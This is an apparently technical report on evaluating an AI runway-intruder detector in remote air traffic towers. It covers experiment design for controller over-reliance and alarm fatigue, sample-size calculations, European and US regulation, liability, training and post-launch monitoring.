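Until the van appears, the detector should mark every aircraft and vehicle. At the traffic level of the DLR simulation, four hours would include about 90 aircraft movements. A controller who has seen 90 correct boxes and no misses can reasonably conclude that the detector misses at most about 3% of ordinary traffic (at a 3.3% miss rate, the chance of no misses in 90 movements is about 5%). During training, researchers would tell controllers that the detector marks nearly all aircraft but only about 88% of intruding vehicles and people. The van then tests whether controllers wrongly extend their confidence in the aircraft boxes to intruders.

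An earlier miss by the detection system would spoil a test of over-reliance, because controllers who had seen it fail might rely on it less. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong advice, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one failure at the start.

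Students did not follow wrong advice more often after a longer reliable period. Among those who had seen no earlier failure, six of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after twenty. The difference is not significant, and it is in the opposite direction to the expected increase in reliance. The groups were small and twenty diagnoses took only two hours, so the experiment can't rule out that length matters. A long reliable period is still the safer choice for a tower study because controllers in service would have months of experience with a detector, though four hours might be no better than two.

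The same experiment also kept participants from anticipating when the session would end. Reichenbach and colleagues told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, then ended the session with a failure in the first or fourth block. In the tower study, the van could appear in what controllers believe is the second-to-last run.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) used a design close to the comparison of A with D. A diagnostic aid worked perfectly for several trials, then gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. A control group never had an aid. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. A missing box resembles missing advice, so the effect in a tower may also be modest. But someone waiting for a diagnosis can probably tell that it hasn't come, whereas a controller can't tell that a box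 is missing without seeing the van.

### A controller can be surprised only once

Most remote tower trials have each controller work in every condition, which requires fewer participants and cancels out differences in ability. This design doesn't work for testing a surprise missed detection, because once a van has appeared on the runway without a detection box around it, the controller will look for another one in the next run, whatever the condition.

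Pilots may be more likely to miss an unexpected event the first time one happens in an experiment. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 flight simulator studies of unexpected events, such as another aircraft entering the runway. When the event was outside the cockpit, pilots missed 50% of those that were the first or only one in the experiment, and 23% of later ones. Part of this gap may be due to cockpit displays that drew pilots' eyes downwards, because more of the first events came from studies that used one. Inside the cockpit, pilots missed 41% of both first and later events.

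The main comparison therefore has to be between different people, each recorded once as having noticed or not. Randomly assigning controllers would make the groups similar on average. This should be done separately within each centre, and separately for controllers who already work with tracking boxes, because that experience might affect how they scan and how much they rely on the boxes.

The surprise must also be kept from anyone who hasn't yet taken part. Controllers at one centre know each other, and a single remark about a van would ruin the study for later participants. Researchers could test a whole centre within a few days, ask participants not to discuss the study until testing there ends, and use a different vehicle and runway position at the next centre. The consent form would say that some details will be withheld until the debriefing.

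After the van, the same controller could continue the session with more intruders, some marked and some not. The researchers would analyse these later trials separately from the first, because they would measure how well people detect intruders they are expecting.

### How many controllers?

Suppose that 90% of controllers notice the van without a detector and only 60% notice it when they are used to one. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of finding this difference, the usual approximation for the number per group is:

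n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.6:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.24) / 0.09 = 28.7

The study would need about 30 controllers per group, or 150 for all five groups. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with small numbers, needs about 38 per group. With only seven per group, the number who took part in the whole DLR simulation, the exact test would detect a difference this large only about 5% of the time.

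A drop of 30 percentage points may be too much to expect. In the pooled studies of pilots, the display that drew their eyes downwards raised the share of first outside events they missed from 33% to 55%. To detect the same difference, the tower study would need 76 controllers per group.

Testing the second hypothesis takes fewer people if the main measure is response time, because a time carries more information than a yes or no. If response times have a standard deviation of five seconds and false alerts add four seconds, about 25 controllers per group would be enough. A landing aircraft covers about 250 metres in those four seconds. Detecting a fall in the share of alerts answered would take more controllers. It would take about 60 per group to detect a fall in responses to true alerts from 95% to 78%, the point at which a lower threshold stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example.

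### What zero misses would prove

If all 30 controllers in a group noticed the van, the researchers could not conclude that controllers always notice it. The highest miss rate p that would still produce no misses at least 5% of the time is given by:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

A true miss rate of nearly 10% is therefore compatible with a test in which nothing was missed. After n events without a miss, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 events without a miss.

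*Multiple Remote Tower for Single European Sky* (Kearney and Li, 2018) reports no safety occurrences in the 50 exercises of the Irish remote control trials at Shannon and Cork, and concludes that the service was at least as safe as that of the local towers. But zero occurrences in 50 exercises are compatible with an occurrence in up to 6% of such exercises. That limit assumes 50 independent tests, but only three controllers took part, and the exercises grew gradually more demanding.

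### When there aren't enough controllers

Finding 150 controllers would be difficult. According to ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin Series* (2023), the German remote centre at Leipzig had 21 controllers for two airports and expected about 30 once it added Dresden. One centre's entire staff would barely fill one group, and some of them would have to keep controlling traffic during the study.

Several centres could run the same study and combine their results. European programmes already run trials at different sites. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Performance Assessment Report*, for example, covers five exercises on remote control of several airports, at different locations and with different prototypes. The centres would have to agree in advance on the same van, the same definition of noticing and the same schedule of false alerts. Each centre should assign controllers to all five groups.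 If one centre with sharp screens supplied most of the unaided controllers and another with poor screens supplied most of those with a detector, the pooled figures would make the detector look harmful even if it made no difference at either centre.

Bayesian analysis makes fuller use of small samples, although it can't replace missing data. It starts with a range of plausible values for each noticing rate and updates it with the results. Suppose that 11 of 12 controllers notice the van without a detector and seven of 12 notice it in group D. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.16, which many readers would take to mean that the study found nothing. A Bayesian analysis that starts by treating every noticing rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible gives a 96% probability that the rate is lower with the detector. The study would therefore be good evidence of the direction of the effect,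 but its size would remain very uncertain, because the drop could plausibly be anywhere between about zero and nearly 60 percentage points.

Results from one centre can then serve as the starting point for the next. The researchers need to publish their starting assumptions for the first centre, and should repeat the analysis with sceptical ones. They shouldn't give the results of the gauge experiments full weight, because watching four gauges isn't the same job as watching an airport.

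A cheaper study could use a simpler task with more events. In *Effects of Lower Frame Rates in a Remote Tower Environment*, Jakobi and Hagl (2018) recorded 80 minutes of real traffic at Braunschweig and showed it at four frame rates, from 2 to 15 frames per second. Seven controllers and five stand-ins pressed a buzzer when they first saw an approaching aircraft or lost sight of a departing one, and answered questions about details such as flashing lights. A detector study could add detection boxes to similar recordings and insert dozens of intruders. It could also use students for parts of the task that need good eyesight more than training. But participants would only be watching for intruders, without controlling traffic, so the results would show what people can see but not what they neglect when busy.

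More events per person also add less than they seem to. In a simulation of three airports that Hamann (2018), in *Multiple Remote Tower*, describes, seven Hungarian controllers each rated how demanding five scenarios were, which gave 35 ratings. If ratings by the same person have a correlation of r, the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative is:

35 / (1 + (5 − 1) × r)

If the correlation r between ratings from the same controller is 0.5, the 35 ratings carry as much information as about 12 independent ones, and if r is 1, as much as seven, one for each controller. The tower study would have to make the same correction for its repeated events.

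### What to measure

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the van | Whether reliance or fatigue affects safety | Why a controller missed it |
| Response time | Delays too short to cause a miss | Whether the delay was distraction or careful checking |
| Gaze on unmarked areas | Whether controllers scan less, even when nothing happens | Whether they took in what they looked at |
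| Controller's d′ and threshold | Whether they see less or have become more reluctant to report | How they handle a single surprise |
| Questions about the situation | What they know at that moment | What they would have checked without the question |
| Workload ratings | Whether the groups felt equally busy | Whether they overlooked anything |
| Trust ratings | What they think of the detector | Whether they rely on it |

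Noticing needs a strict definition, such as the controller mentioning the van or acting to keep the aircraft away from it within 40 seconds of the van entering the runway. That leaves the 20 seconds that Allendoerfer and his co-workers regarded as the minimum for controller, pilot and aircraft to respond. Scorers should work from recordings without boxes or alert sounds, so that they don't know which group each controller was in.

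Controllers who never notice the van have no response time, and leaving them out can reverse the result. If nine of ten unaided controllers notice it after an average of 12 seconds, and only the six most alert of ten controllers with a detector notice it after an average of 10 seconds, the detector appears to speed people up. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, avoids this by counting each miss as "not noticed within 40 seconds".

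Gaze data are the best evidence of reliance before anything goes wrong. An eye tracker can record how long controllers go without checking the empty runway, and it collects hours of data from each controller instead of a single yes-or-no result. Researchers should separately count looks at aircraft that the detection system has boxed.

Controllers can look at information without taking it in. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, five had called up all the information that proved it wrong, but four of those five seemed not to have absorbed it. All five would have looked careful in eye-tracking data, so the tower study needs to measure both where controllers look and what they notice.

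The later series of expected intruders gives the controller's own d′ and threshold, which distinguish two explanations for missed vans. Suppose controllers without a detector report 90% of intruders and wrongly report an intruder in 5% of empty scenes, which gives a d′ of 2.9. If those with a detector report 75% and are wrong in 1% of empty scenes, their d′ is 3.0. They can tell intruders from empty runway just as well, but want more evidence before reporting one when there is no box, which training might correct. If they report 75% and are still wrong in 5% of empty scenes, their d′ is only 2.3, which means they are worse at telling intruders from empty runway.

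A reanalysis of the Erfurt trial by Fürstenau, Friedrich and colleagues (2013), in *Remote Control Towers*, found that in the worst case, controllers' d′ for judging manoeuvres was up to three times lower on video than in the tower. This is much less reassuring than the similar percentages for landing gear in the first analysis, so the tower study should also record false reports and unanswered questions.

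Questions about the situation can spoil the surprise, because a controller who is asked whether the runway is clear will check it. The researchers should hold such questions until just after the van, when they can blank the screens and ask what was on the runway and when the controller last looked there.

### Why trust ratings aren't enough

Controllers' ratings of how much they trust the detector may not match how they use it, though ratings are easy to collect from everyone. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks among students who had seen no failure, while the share of relevant data they checked didn't change significantly. An early failure lowered both trust and reliance, so the two are related, but the effect on behaviour was small. Students who had seen the failure checked 97% of the relevant data, and the others checked 92%.

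This mismatch between ratings and performance also occurs in remote towers. When Jakobi and Hagl lowered the video frame rate, controllers rated the picture worse, but the distance at which they detected aircraft did not change significantly. They did see flashing lights less well at two frames per second. With only seven controllers, the study could easily have missed a small change in distance, but ratings alone would have suggested a problem with detecting aircraft that the distance measurements didn't show.

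Reliance depends on more than trust. Controllers may scan the whole runway because the rules require it, even if they trust the detector, or rely on the detector when busy even if they distrust it, as some users of the Canadian target tracker seem to have done. Trust ratings are still worth collecting because they may help explain the behaviour. Researchers should ask for them before the last run, among questions about the screens and the radio, because a controller who has just overlooked a van will give a different answer.

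### Simulation, shadow mode and operational logs

| | Simulation | Shadow mode | Operational logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Artificial scenes and no real danger | Real video, weather and detector, but no responsibility for traffic | Real work over months or years |
| Number of events | As many as the script contains, but one surprise per person | Very few intruders unless researchers stage them | Many false alerts and very few intruders |
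| Safety | No risk to aircraft | No risk from watching; staged intruders need strict control | No added risk, but no deliberate tests |

Researchers can safely put a van in front of a landing aircraft, and have the detection system leave it unmarked, only in a simulator. The main weakness of a simulator is that the controllers know nobody can die. They may scan less than they do at work for that reason, or they may scan more because someone is watching. Either effect would apply to all five groups, so the differences between groups are more trustworthy than the rate at which each group notices the van.

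In passive shadow mode, according to SESAR's *Single Remote Tower Validation Strategy*, the new system doesn't interfere with the control of traffic. Controllers still face real rain, glare and detector errors. In a three-week trial reported by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, twelve Swedish controllers in Malmö watched the traffic at Ängelholm, 100 kilometres away, by day, at dawn, in darkness and in low visibility. That is a good range of conditions, but an airport with four runway intrusions a year, as in the earlier example, would have a 79% chance of having none in three weeks.

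Staging events helps such a study. At Erfurt, Friedrich and Möhlenbrink used DLR's research aircraft and a vehicle that set out target boards to collect 1,326 pairs of answers from eight controllers in four days. The experimenter had a separate radio link to the aircraft and could change the plan if other traffic appeared. Planning for the aircraft began in 2008, four years before the trial in 2012. Researchers could not stage a van on a live runway, but they could use a closed runway or add an artificial van to the pictures that only the shadow controllers see.

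Shadow controllers have no pilots to talk to and no strips to update, so they have more time to look at the panorama. This is a serious drawback for testing the first hypothesis, because in the gauge experiments over-reliance appeared only when people had other tasks. The Irish trials avoided this problem because the remote controllers handled real traffic. Similar trials would be good for recording gaze with a detector switched on and off, but not for hiding intruders.

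Logs are the only realistic way to follow controllers for months. If a remote tower records each alert, what triggered it and when the controller reacted, researchers can check whether responses slow down after a run of false alerts. They could compare foggy weeks with clear ones, since fog may produce many more false alerts. But fog also makes an airport harder to run, so they would have to compare responses in similar conditions, such as on clear mornings that follow weeks with many false alerts and those that follow weeks with few.

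Even 14 airports would produce only about 49 true alerts a year, assuming the earlier figures of four intrusions per airport and a hit rate of 88%. Most of the analysis would therefore have to use false alerts that were plausible enough to be worth checking.

Logs are an incomplete measure of over-reliance because an intruder missed by both the detector and the controller is recorded only if it causes an accident or someone else reports it. A tower where controllers rely heavily on the detector could therefore log fewer missed detections than one where controllers often spot what it missed. Researchers could look for unrecorded intrusions by reviewing a random sample of the recorded video, but at four intrusions a year they would need to watch a very large amount of it.

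### Results for and against over-reliance

The first hypothesis would be best supported if group D noticed the van much less often than the unaided controllers and had also scanned less beforehand. If 27 of 30 unaided controllers noticed the van and only 18 of 30 in group D did, the difference would be 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 9 to 51). If the gaze data also showed that group D had been leaving the runway unchecked for longer since the first day, reliance would be a much better explanation than chance. A drop in noticing without any change in gaze would suggest that controllers looked at the van without taking it in.

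These results would show reliance, but not necessarily over-reliance. Even if controllers noticed only 60% of unmarked intruders, a detector with a hit rate of 88% would raise the share of all intruders they noticed from 90% to 95%, provided they noticed every marked one. To test for over-reliance, researchers could compare how often controllers check the runway with how often they should. Under the simple model described earlier, a hit rate of 88% justifies waiting about 2.9 times as long between checks, so controllers who checked every 20 seconds without a detector could check about every 58 seconds with one. Checking every 50 seconds would be within that limit, but checking every three minutes would be strong evidence of over-reliance.

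Equal noticing rates would count against the hypothesis, but a small study could not rule out a moderate drop. If 27 of 30 controllers in each group noticed the van, a drop of up to about 15 percentage points would still be possible. The study would need about 140 controllers per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point drop. Similar scanning in both groups would strengthen the case against the hypothesis considerably, because controllers who look at the empty runway just as often are at least not using the boxes as a substitute for looking.

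### Results for and against alarm fatigue

To test the second hypothesis, alarm fatigue, the researchers should measure how long the controller takes to look at the van after the true alert and, separately, how long they then take to act. If controllers who have heard 24 false alerts take six seconds to look instead of two, or don't look at all, they are treating the alert as less urgent, which would support alarm fatigue. If they look just as quickly but spend longer with the zoom camera before telling the aircraft to go around, they are checking more carefully, so the false alerts have caused a delay but not alarm fatigue.

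The hypothesis would lose support if both groups were equally fast and the confidence interval excluded a delay long enough to matter, say three seconds. It would also lose support if the slower group had been busier at that moment, for instance because someone had to read back a clearance. Scripting the same radio calls for everyone should prevent most such differences in workload.

A negative result after four hours would not show what happens after a year. Researchers could learn more about that from logs. If controllers at several airports answered plausible alerts as quickly after months with many false alerts as after months with few, with similar traffic and weather, it would be hard to argue that alarm fatigue is a general problem in remote towers. Alarm fatigue would be hard to deny if their responses slowed with each month of many false alerts and recovered after the airport reduced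 them.

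## What do regulators require, and how are controllers trained and the system monitored?

An air navigation service provider can switch on a detector without waiting for such a study. European law requires the provider to assess whether the change is safe, but leaves most decisions about the detector, such as how many intruders it may miss, to the provider and its national authority.

### European rules

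European aviation regulations are binding. "Acceptable means of compliance" describe one way to comply with a regulation, and a provider can use another if its authority agrees. Guidance material only explains and recommends.

EASA's advice on tracking boxes is guidance material. The latest version, Issue 3, has applied since April 2023, according to EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Guidance Material on Remote Aerodrome Air Traffic Services* (2026).

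The main binding rules are in Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which applies to air traffic services in general. A provider that changes its equipment or procedures must identify the hazards, assess the risks and set criteria for monitoring whether the service stays safe. It must also have contingency plans and competent staff. Adding an automated detector is such a change, so these duties apply even though the regulation does not set a minimum hit rate.

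EASA's *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome traffic services* recommends an in-depth evaluation of any such aid. It warns that a provider may come to depend on an overlay for "situational awareness or capacity" and then lose it, and it advises providers to prepare procedures for that case. This covers a detector that stops working, but not one that misses a single van while it marks everything else correctly. EASA also wants controllers to be able to detect technical failures, such as a frozen or delayed picture, but a detector may miss a van without any technical failure.

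EASA considers a human factors assessment necessary for providers to meet the binding rules. A human factors specialist should lead the assessment, which should use the final system, for example in simulations and shadow mode. EASA recommends but does not require that the assessment be independent. EASA's checklist includes visual tracking, boredom, and controllers' trust in the accuracy and reliability of the picture. A provider could satisfy the trust item with high trust ratings, even though too much trust contributes to over-reliance.

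The guidance also reproduces a list of hazards from SESAR's safety work, including that remote air traffic control "fails to detect in time runway incursions". Providers can start from this list but should adapt it to their own airport. A good assessment would cover whether the detector makes missed or late detection of incursions less likely overall, taking into account its effect on how controllers scan.

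### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK CAA's *Remote tower operations Guidance Material* (2021) adopted the EASA guidance that applied on 31 December 2020, which was the edition before Issue 3. Its references to EU regulations now mean the versions kept in UK law. That edition already had sections on visual aids, human factors and degraded operation, but EASA has since added others, including one on involving controllers and other users throughout a project.

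In the United States, the FAA approves the design of a remote tower system. In its handbook for controllers, Order JO 7110.65, it instructs those in towers to scan runways visually as much as possible, and this duty still applies when they use a display with boxes. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on the safety of AI distinguishes systems that finish learning before use from those that keep learning in service. The neural networks described earlier belong to the first group, which is easier to test because the software doesn't change between updates. The roadmap is a plan rather than a rule, and it mainly concerns aircraft.

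### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. As adopted, its list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not air traffic control. The Act mostly leaves aviation to aviation law, but the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components.

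One of those requirements is that people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. If future air traffic rules adopt this requirement, suppliers and providers would have to address over-reliance explicitly.

It is unclear whether a detector that only draws boxes is a safety component. The 2024 text includes components whose failure endangers people. A supplier could argue that a missing box endangers nobody because the controller is still watching the runway. That argument fails if controllers have come to rely on the boxes, so the detector's legal status may depend on how controllers use it.

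In November 2025 EASA proposed its own detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal classifies AI by how much the system does for the human, and a detector that only marks objects would probably belong to the lowest level, assistance. It was meant as a general basis, to be applied to particular fields of aviation in a second step. It doesn't bind providers by itself, so for now the safest assumption is that a learned detector has to meet the same general duties as any other change to the system.

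### Who answers for a missed intruder?

Several parties could share the blame if a controller clears an aircraft to land while a van that the detector has not marked is on the runway. The controller is the most obvious, because European provisions expect a continuous watch on the runways and taxiways whether or not the display draws boxes around objects. The provider chose the detector, assessed its risks and trained the controller. The manufacturer designed the detector, and the authority may have reviewed its introduction.

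National law determines how a court would divide liability. EU Regulation 376/2014 protects staff from punishment by their employer for honest mistakes revealed by occurrence reports, but not for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. It doesn't prevent criminal prosecution. A controller who gradually shortened their runway scans over several months without deciding to would seem to have made an honest mistake.

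New EU product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They let people injured by a defective product claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. But a single miss would hardly prove a defect, because a detector sold with a hit rate of 88% is expected to miss 12% of objects. Injured passengers would have a stronger case if the manufacturer had concealed that the hit rate was much lower in rain.

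*Guidance Material for Remote and Digital Towers* (2023), from the air navigation service providers' body CANSO, supports the effort to develop common international standards. Standards can settle how suppliers test a detector, but not who is liable when it misses something. IFATCA's general policy on automation is that controllers' legal responsibilities must be clear, and that safeguards should keep controllers active rather than passive users. Keeping controllers active is harder than making their responsibilities clear, because a rule requiring them to keep scanning doesn't ensure that they do.

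### Is an advisory detector harmless?

Providers may describe a detector as advisory, meaning that it only points things out and the controller makes every decision. It may then seem that the detector can't reduce safety, since a controller would be no worse off if it missed a van than if there were no detector.

This is true only if controllers scan as well as they did before. People in the gauge experiment overlooked many faults despite a warning that the software was unreliable. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers did worse on a conflict when they had an imperfect aid, even though they made every decision themselves. Calling a detector advisory therefore affects who is responsible more than the risk.

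It can also mislead a safety assessment. Suppose that controllers notice 95% of intruders unaided. To be cautious, the provider gives the detector no credit and assumes that they will still notice 95% once it is in use. If the detector marks 88% of intruders and controllers notice all of those, but only 40% of the unmarked ones, the total is 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.40, or 92.8%. The supposedly cautious assumption was too optimistic. (These numbers are illustrations.)

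One way to check whether a detector is only advisory is to ask what the provider would do if it failed for a week. The detector may be advisory if the provider would carry on with the same traffic and staff. If the provider would have to reduce traffic, bring in a second controller or stop serving two airports from one position, the operation depends on the detector, and the safety assessment should reflect that.

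### What controllers learn

A European controller needs approved training for each airport. The binding rules reproduced in EASA's *ATCO.D.045 Composition of unit training* require this training to cover human factors, abnormal situations and emergencies. The training plan must list the abnormal situations specific to the post, and the training provider must review the plan at least every three years. Under the acceptable means of compliance, controllers should practise these situations mainly on simulators and, since August 2024, should also be able to describe the "advantages and constraints of automation".

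EASA's *AMC and GM to Part ATCO* (2019) recommends a conversion course for controllers who move from an ordinary tower to a remote one. The course should cover the limits of the cameras, the effects of weather, overlays and seasonal settings. The document's examples of failures to prepare for are partial or complete loss of the picture, a corrupt, delayed or frozen picture, and loss of the zoom camera. They do not include a faulty detector, although an older list, apparently from 2015, did include the loss or degradation of the labelling system.

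Controllers are therefore certain to practise detector failures only if the training organisation has identified such failures as an abnormal situation. Even then, the simplest exercise is to switch off all the detection boxes, which controllers will notice quickly. To practise with a detector that misses an object, they would need an exercise in which one van has no box but the boxes otherwise appear as normal.

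### DLR's study of a conversion course

*From Tower to Center* (Metz, Hagl and Jakobi, 2026) describes a conversion course at DLR in 2024, where eight controllers from Braunschweig and five flight information officers from Emden trained for the new remote centre in Lower Saxony. After an introduction to the equipment, each completed four 45-minute simulated runs and then a one-hour exam, which everyone passed. They could have a zoom camera follow a selected aircraft or vehicle, and the panorama highlighted the aircraft it was tracking.

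The participants rated their awareness and their trust in the system after each run, on scales from 0 to 6.

| Average rating | First run | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, controllers | 4.42 | 5.04 |
| Awareness, flight information officers | 4.27 | 5.50 |
| Trust, controllers | 3.04 | 3.46 |
| Trust, flight information officers | 4.83 | 5.30 |

All four averages rose, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The groups were too small to detect such small increases reliably. If each controller's two trust ratings have a correlation of 0.5, a study would need nearly 80 controllers to have an 80% chance of detecting one.

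The statistical tests are also doubtful, so the averages are more informative than the p-values. Metz and colleagues report identical test results for trust and awareness in both groups, which looks like a copying error. They also name a test meant for comparing different people, although they were comparing the same people at two times.

The researchers interpret the rise in trust as staff adjusting to the new workplace. That is plausible, but more trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. The runs varied in the amount and type of traffic, but the paper describes none in which tracking failed or followed the wrong aircraft, so the rise in trust doesn't show whether controllers would notice such errors.

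The flight information officers reported much more trust than the controllers in the exam (5.30 against 3.46). All five had come straight from training and had never worked in an ordinary tower. Metz and colleagues suggest that this made them more positive about the technology, or that they needed to rely on it less because they have fewer responsibilities. If the first explanation is right, new staff at remote towers may need particular attention, because they have no experience of watching an airfield without such aids. The study can't separate the two explanations, because it included only five flight information officers and their job differed from the controllers'.

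### Does practising failures help?

Experiments in another field suggest that experiencing an aid's failures helps somewhat. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people supervise a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than the others. The training reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it. Students in a study by Reichenbach and colleagues likewise followed wrong advice less often if they had seen an earlier failure.

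The benefit may be smaller in a tower, where the controller has no advice to check when a box is missing. The experiments also don't show whether one failure during training still affects behaviour a year later.

Practising failures is still worth doing because it takes few resources. A refresher session could include several ordinary runs and one with an intruder that the system does not mark, in a different place each year. The instructor could then use an eye-tracking recording to show the controller how long the runway went unchecked. Most runs should have no such intruder, or controllers will learn to search harder in the simulator than they do at work. The session should also include true alerts, so that controllers don't learn only to distrust the system.

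### After launch

The table separates what European law requires from what EASA recommends and what each provider has to decide for itself.

| Step | Status in the EU |
|---|---|
| Assess safety before introducing or changing the detector | Required |
| Set criteria for monitoring the service after the change | Required |
| Plan for serious loss of service | Required |
| Report runway incursions | Required |
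| Prepare a procedure for losing the boxes | Recommended |
| Record the screen as the controller saw it, with boxes | Recommended |
| Ask controllers for feedback after launch | Regular consultation with users required; including affected staff recommended |
| Sample video for misses that nobody reported | Left to the provider |
| Repeat the checks each season | Left to the provider |
| Set a hit rate below which the boxes go off | Left to the provider |

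Much of the monitoring depends on recordings. EASA suggests recording both the sensor data and the picture on the controller's screen, so that an investigator can see whether an intruder was visible to the cameras and whether the system drew a box around it. EASA recommends this to support accident and incident investigations, but a provider could also review the recordings for misses that caused no incident. It would have to respect national privacy law, and should agree with controllers that it won't use these reviews to discipline them.

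Reviewers can look for missed detections by checking video of vehicles that had permission to be on the runway. Radio recordings show when each vehicle entered, so a reviewer can check whether the system drew a box around it and how soon. Patrol records can supply similar cases with birds and deer. This works better than relying on controllers' reports, which leave out misses the controllers didn't notice, or watching random hours of video, which contain few intruders.

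Suppose a reviewer checks 200 such entries and finds 24 without a box. The hit rate is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 92%. With only 50 winter entries and the same hit rate, the interval would be 76% to 94%, so an airport that wants separate figures for snow or darkness needs to sample more entries from those conditions. The result is probably an upper limit on the hit rate for intruders, because airport vehicles often have bright paint and flashing lights, which may make them easier to detect than a lost driver's grey car.

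False detections and slow responses to alerts are easier to find, because the recordings show both. A sudden increase in false detections might have a simple cause, such as a dirty lens or a new sign beside the taxiway.

### Updates and seasons

A new version of the detector is a change to the system, so the provider has to assess it under the binding rules. The provider can compare the old and new versions by running both on the same stored video. Suppose the old version marks 440 objects in 500 clips that contain one object each, and the new version marks 445. The hit rate has risen from 88% to 89%, but the new version could have found 25 objects that the old one missed and missed 20 that the old one found. Controllers may have learned where the old version was weak, so they need to know about the 20 new misses. The provider should save difficult clips for these comparisons, including every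 known miss, before the normal storage period ends.

Winter doesn't automatically lead to a new assessment because the software stays the same, but snow, low sun and long nights may change the hit rate more than an update would. Repeating the check of runway entries each season would detect such a change. A provider that launches in May should be especially careful, since its controllers will have seen the system perform well for months before the first difficult weather.

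### When to switch the boxes off

A provider could compare the detector's sampled hit rate with controllers' unaided hit rate in the same conditions. If controllers would notice 80% of vehicles at dusk without boxes, a detector with a hit rate below 80% could do more harm than good once they stop looking for unmarked vehicles. The provider should either show that controllers are still scanning well enough or switch the boxes off at dusk. It would need a simulator trial to estimate the unaided rate, and should allow a margin for error.

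Alerts need a separate limit. If controllers have begun to answer plausible alerts more slowly, the provider could raise the threshold or suspend the alert while it looks for the cause. It should tell every controller on duty about the change, because at Guam the authorities' response to nuisance warnings also removed the true one.

Controllers may not immediately return to their earlier way of working when the boxes are switched off. In the gauge experiment, people who were used to a constant hit rate still lagged behind the others after the software failed. A tower that loses its boxes should therefore have extra protection for a while, such as more space between arrivals or a second person to check the runway. Controllers could also stay in practice by working some ordinary shifts without boxes, in good weather and light traffic.
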